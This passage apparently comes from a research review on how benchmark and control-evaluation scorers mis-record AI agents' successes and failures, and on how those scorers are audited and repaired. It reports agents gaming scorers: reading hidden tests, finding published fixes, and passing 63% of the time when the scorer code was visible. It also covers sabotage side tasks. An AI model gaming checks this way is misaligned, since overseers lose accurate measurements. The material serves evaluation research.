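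Some of the other 65 passes on Agents' Last Exam were earned, because a pass also fails the fourth check if the agent's later results vary. This was the most common reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench, affecting 68 of the 180 passes. Rejecting such runs would be a mistake in a control evaluation, because if an agent really leaks passwords in one run out of five, the harm happened in that run and the scorer was right to record it. The fourth check is still useful there for showing how much the rate could vary by chance, and the first two can reveal recorded successes that never happened.

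Tracing can't reliably distinguish a program that calculates an answer from one that merely contains it. Sediqin and colleagues tested the check by inserting correct answers into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 cases when nothing in the run had produced the value, but only 2 of 45 when a program run by the agent had written it. Its positive verdicts were more reliable. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand for two models on Agents' Last Exam and confirmed all 63 findings of gaming.

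Evaluators also need to separate attempted gaming from gaming that affected the score. *UserSWE* (2026) audits runs on its coding benchmark for 13 conditions, but treats a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict. If an agent looks for the answers, finds nothing and then does the work, its pass still counts.

### Checking recorded failures

Gaming detectors mostly check runs that were scored as passes, so they miss successes that were wrongly scored as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs recorded as failures in five benchmarks where agents operate websites and desktop software. Two model judges labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. Nobody saw the others' labels.

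The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on each of two others.

These are shares of recorded failures, so 10.7% is not an estimate of β, the share of real successes that the scorer misses. In the first example of 1,000 attack runs, the scorer missed 20 of 100 real successes, so β was 20%, but those 20 made up only 2.3% of the 875 recorded failures. If 10.7% of the recorded failures had been real successes, the scorer would have missed 94 successful attacks instead of 20, and the true attack success rate would have been about 17% instead of 10%.

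Disagreement between two scorers can show where to look for scoring errors. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared a model judge with programmed checks on runs by web agents. A person who could not see either verdict labelled 120 runs, chosen to include extra cases where the scorers disagreed. When only one scorer had recorded a pass, the person agreed with the pass in 53 of 60 runs. The usual error in these disagreements was therefore a missed success, and an evaluator who looked only for unearned passes would have overlooked most of the errors.

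Finding such errors can take expert knowledge. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the people who wrote each research task read three runs by GPT-6 Astra and explained why the agent had failed. Other reviewers then checked those explanations against the files. This process revealed correct results that the benchmark had marked as failures. Side tasks that depend on specialist knowledge may need similar reviewers.

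### Why blocking one route is not enough

Evaluators usually confirm a repair by replaying the recorded hack, which should now fail, and a reference solution, which should still pass. Luo and colleagues show that a repair can meet both conditions and still leave the loophole open. They distinguish closing a route, which means the recorded hack no longer reaches the protected information, from closing a channel. They treat a channel as closed when none of the agents the evaluators tried reached the information by any route in fresh attempts.

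They tested this distinction in three repairs. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the settings contained the identifier of the published fix, but the software that ran the benchmark ignored that field, so editing it would have had no effect. The repair had to remove the fix from the environment the agent used.

The robot reconstruction task needed a broader block because the three models had found the published description in different places online. Cutting off all outside network access kept the models from reaching any of them.

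In the third task, the first repair removed the route through the version history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. Replaying the old attempt suggested that the repair had worked, but in one of seven new attempts the model read the copy. After the researchers removed the copy, they ran the task again with two models. One run passed legitimately, and no run accessed the hidden test.

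That is encouraging but weak evidence. If one attempt in seven still reached the information, eight fresh attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. Evaluators would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

Fresh runs also show whether the task is still possible. If every fresh run fails after a repair, Luo and colleagues report the task as sealed but not yet validated for reuse.

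### Repeated repair and what it costs

After a scorer is repaired once, agents often find a different weakness. When Wang and colleagues patched their benchmarks, almost none of the original demonstration hacks still worked, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched versions. The patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of auditing and repair lowered the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them, though a stronger auditor might find hacks that BenchJack missed.

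The other benchmarks had more basic design problems, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches can't fix these problems and that designers need to rebuild the evaluation. Zhong and colleagues describe a task where the agent has to overwrite a file so that nobody can recover it. In the test environment, overwriting leaves the same traces as ordinary deletion, so no scorer could tell them apart. A side task like this would need a new environment or a different definition of success.

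Zeng and colleagues automated the cycle of finding and repairing weaknesses in scorers. They first moved scoring to a separate machine and copied only the agent's expected output there. One model then tried to game the scorer, and another repaired each weakness the first one found. Before accepting a repair, the system checked that the repair had not weakened or changed the task's requirements, replayed known honest solutions, and had a fresh agent attempt the task honestly. The table shows how well the repaired scorers resisted gaming by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

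| Scorer | Gaming attempts that passed, scorer hidden | Gaming attempts that passed, scorer visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate machine | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair after collecting several hacks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Up to 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Up to 15 rounds without validation | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

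Separating the scorer more than halved successful gaming without apparently hindering honest work, so it is a good first repair. But it made little difference when Opus 5 could read the scorer's code. After all the rounds of repair, the model still succeeded in 63% of its attempts when it could see the code, compared with 12% when it couldn't. Evaluators can tell an agent what harm the side task requires without giving it the code that checks for that harm.

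The last row shows why repairs need validation. Scorers repaired without it were slightly harder to game but rejected far more honest attempts. Replaying old solutions catches only some of these wrongful rejections. In one task, a repaired scorer accepted all 11 known solutions, and only a fresh attempt revealed that it would have rejected a new solution that needed an extra file.

Zhong and colleagues saw a more extreme failure on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. To save effort, they validated the repairs using only a reference solution. The final scorer rejected every gaming attempt, but it also rejected every honest one, because the repairs had blocked the standard way of submitting a program. Validation missed this because the reference solution didn't use that method. After they relaxed the excessive restrictions, honest pass rates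 returned to 92% and 98% for the two models tested, and gaming attempts still failed. In a control evaluation, a side-task scorer that rejected everything would produce an attack success rate of zero and make any protocol look perfectly safe.

Smaller errors can also distort results. In another test by Zhong and colleagues, on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, repairing the scorers cut successful gaming from 39% to 17% of attempts, but it also cut honest passes from 76% to 65%, a loss of about one in seven. If a repair had the same effect on the side-task scorer in the example of 1,000 attack runs, the scorer would record 69 of the 100 real successes instead of 80. If the repair also lowered α from 5% to 1%, the scorer would count 9 failures as successes instead of 45, and the recorded attack success rate would fall from 12.5% to 7.8%. Since the true rate is 10%, the repair would make the protocol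 look safer than it is instead of less safe.

### A checking procedure for paired scorers

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts on ordinary benchmarks, but no published control evaluation appears to have tested them together.

Before running any attacks, evaluators should create control runs with known outcomes for each side task, including some that really do the harm (positive controls) and some that do not (negative controls). The controls should also cover the main task, because doing one task can affect the score for the other. For the sales report, where the main task is to tidy the layout and the side task is to make the totals wrong, six runs would be a reasonable start.

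| Control run | Correct side-task verdict | Correct main-task verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Fail | Fail |
| Layout tidied | Fail | Pass |
| Totals made wrong | Pass | Fail |
| Layout tidied and totals made wrong | Pass | Pass |
| Layout tidied, totals file saved with the same figures | Fail | Pass |
| Layout tidied, report made to show last year's totals | Pass | Pass |

The scorer that checks only whether the totals file changed would score the side task correctly in the first four runs and incorrectly in the last two. Near misses and alternative ways of causing the harm are therefore more informative than the obvious cases. *Back to Basics* created near misses by cutting off recordings of successful runs just before the last required step, and evaluators could do the same with recordings of successful attacks.

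Positive controls are especially important when no attack succeeds, because an attack success rate of zero could come from a strong protocol or from a scorer that can't record a success. *ProbeAgent* (2026) audited nine test environments that every agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions, so the tasks were at least possible. But a reference solution is already in the format its scorer accepts. In a manual sample of 20 environments from the same study, six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format, and replaying the reference solution would not reveal the ambiguity. The controls should therefore include valid results in more than one format.

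Evaluators can script much of this work. BashArena combines four side tasks with 628 main tasks, so one script per side task could create a positive control for every pair. Evaluators should also run the side-task scorer on all the honest runs and explain any side-task success it records.

To estimate α and β, evaluators need a blind audit of real runs, because the designers of control runs choose the cases. They would draw random samples of recorded successes and recorded failures, separately for each protocol and for attack and honest runs. Reviewers would judge both tasks in each run, because the two scorers may be wrong about the same runs. They would not see the scorers' verdicts or the monitor's flag. Hiding which protocol was in use would also help, though the record of the run may reveal it. Evaluators can add runs where detectors disagree, as long as they give those runs less weight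 in the estimate.

The way evaluators repair an error found in the audit affects what the evaluation measures. Cutting off the agent's internet access may close a loophole in the main task, but it may also prevent some real attacks, in which case the repair has become part of the protocol. Moving the scorer to a separate machine avoids this problem, but for a side task, evaluators must decide how much of the agent's machine to copy for scoring. If they copy too little, they may miss the harm, and if they copy everything, they may include files the agent has tampered with. If they have to restrict the agent, they should apply the same restriction to every protocol they compare, in both honest and attack runs.

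After each repair, the evaluators should repeat the control runs and use the new scorer on all the saved runs, including those of attack policies that the red team rejected. This requires a saved copy of each machine's final state. Some scorers can't run on saved work, as Sediqin and colleagues found for 11 of their 108 tasks on Agents' Last Exam, so the evaluators would need new runs for those tasks. The red team should then repeat its elicitation, because the old scorer's errors may have determined which attack policy it kept. The evaluators should also audit the newly selected policy, since it may have found another loophole.

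Auditing mainly requires people's time. Keeping the list of audit conditions for *UserSWE* up to date takes about one person-day for each batch of runs, even though a model applies the list. In the example of 1,000 attack runs, reading all 125 recorded successes and 100 of the recorded failures would take one reviewer 75 hours at 20 minutes a run. A second reviewer would double that, and every additional protocol needs its own sample. Evaluators can save some of this time by starting the audit only after both scorers have scored every control run correctly.
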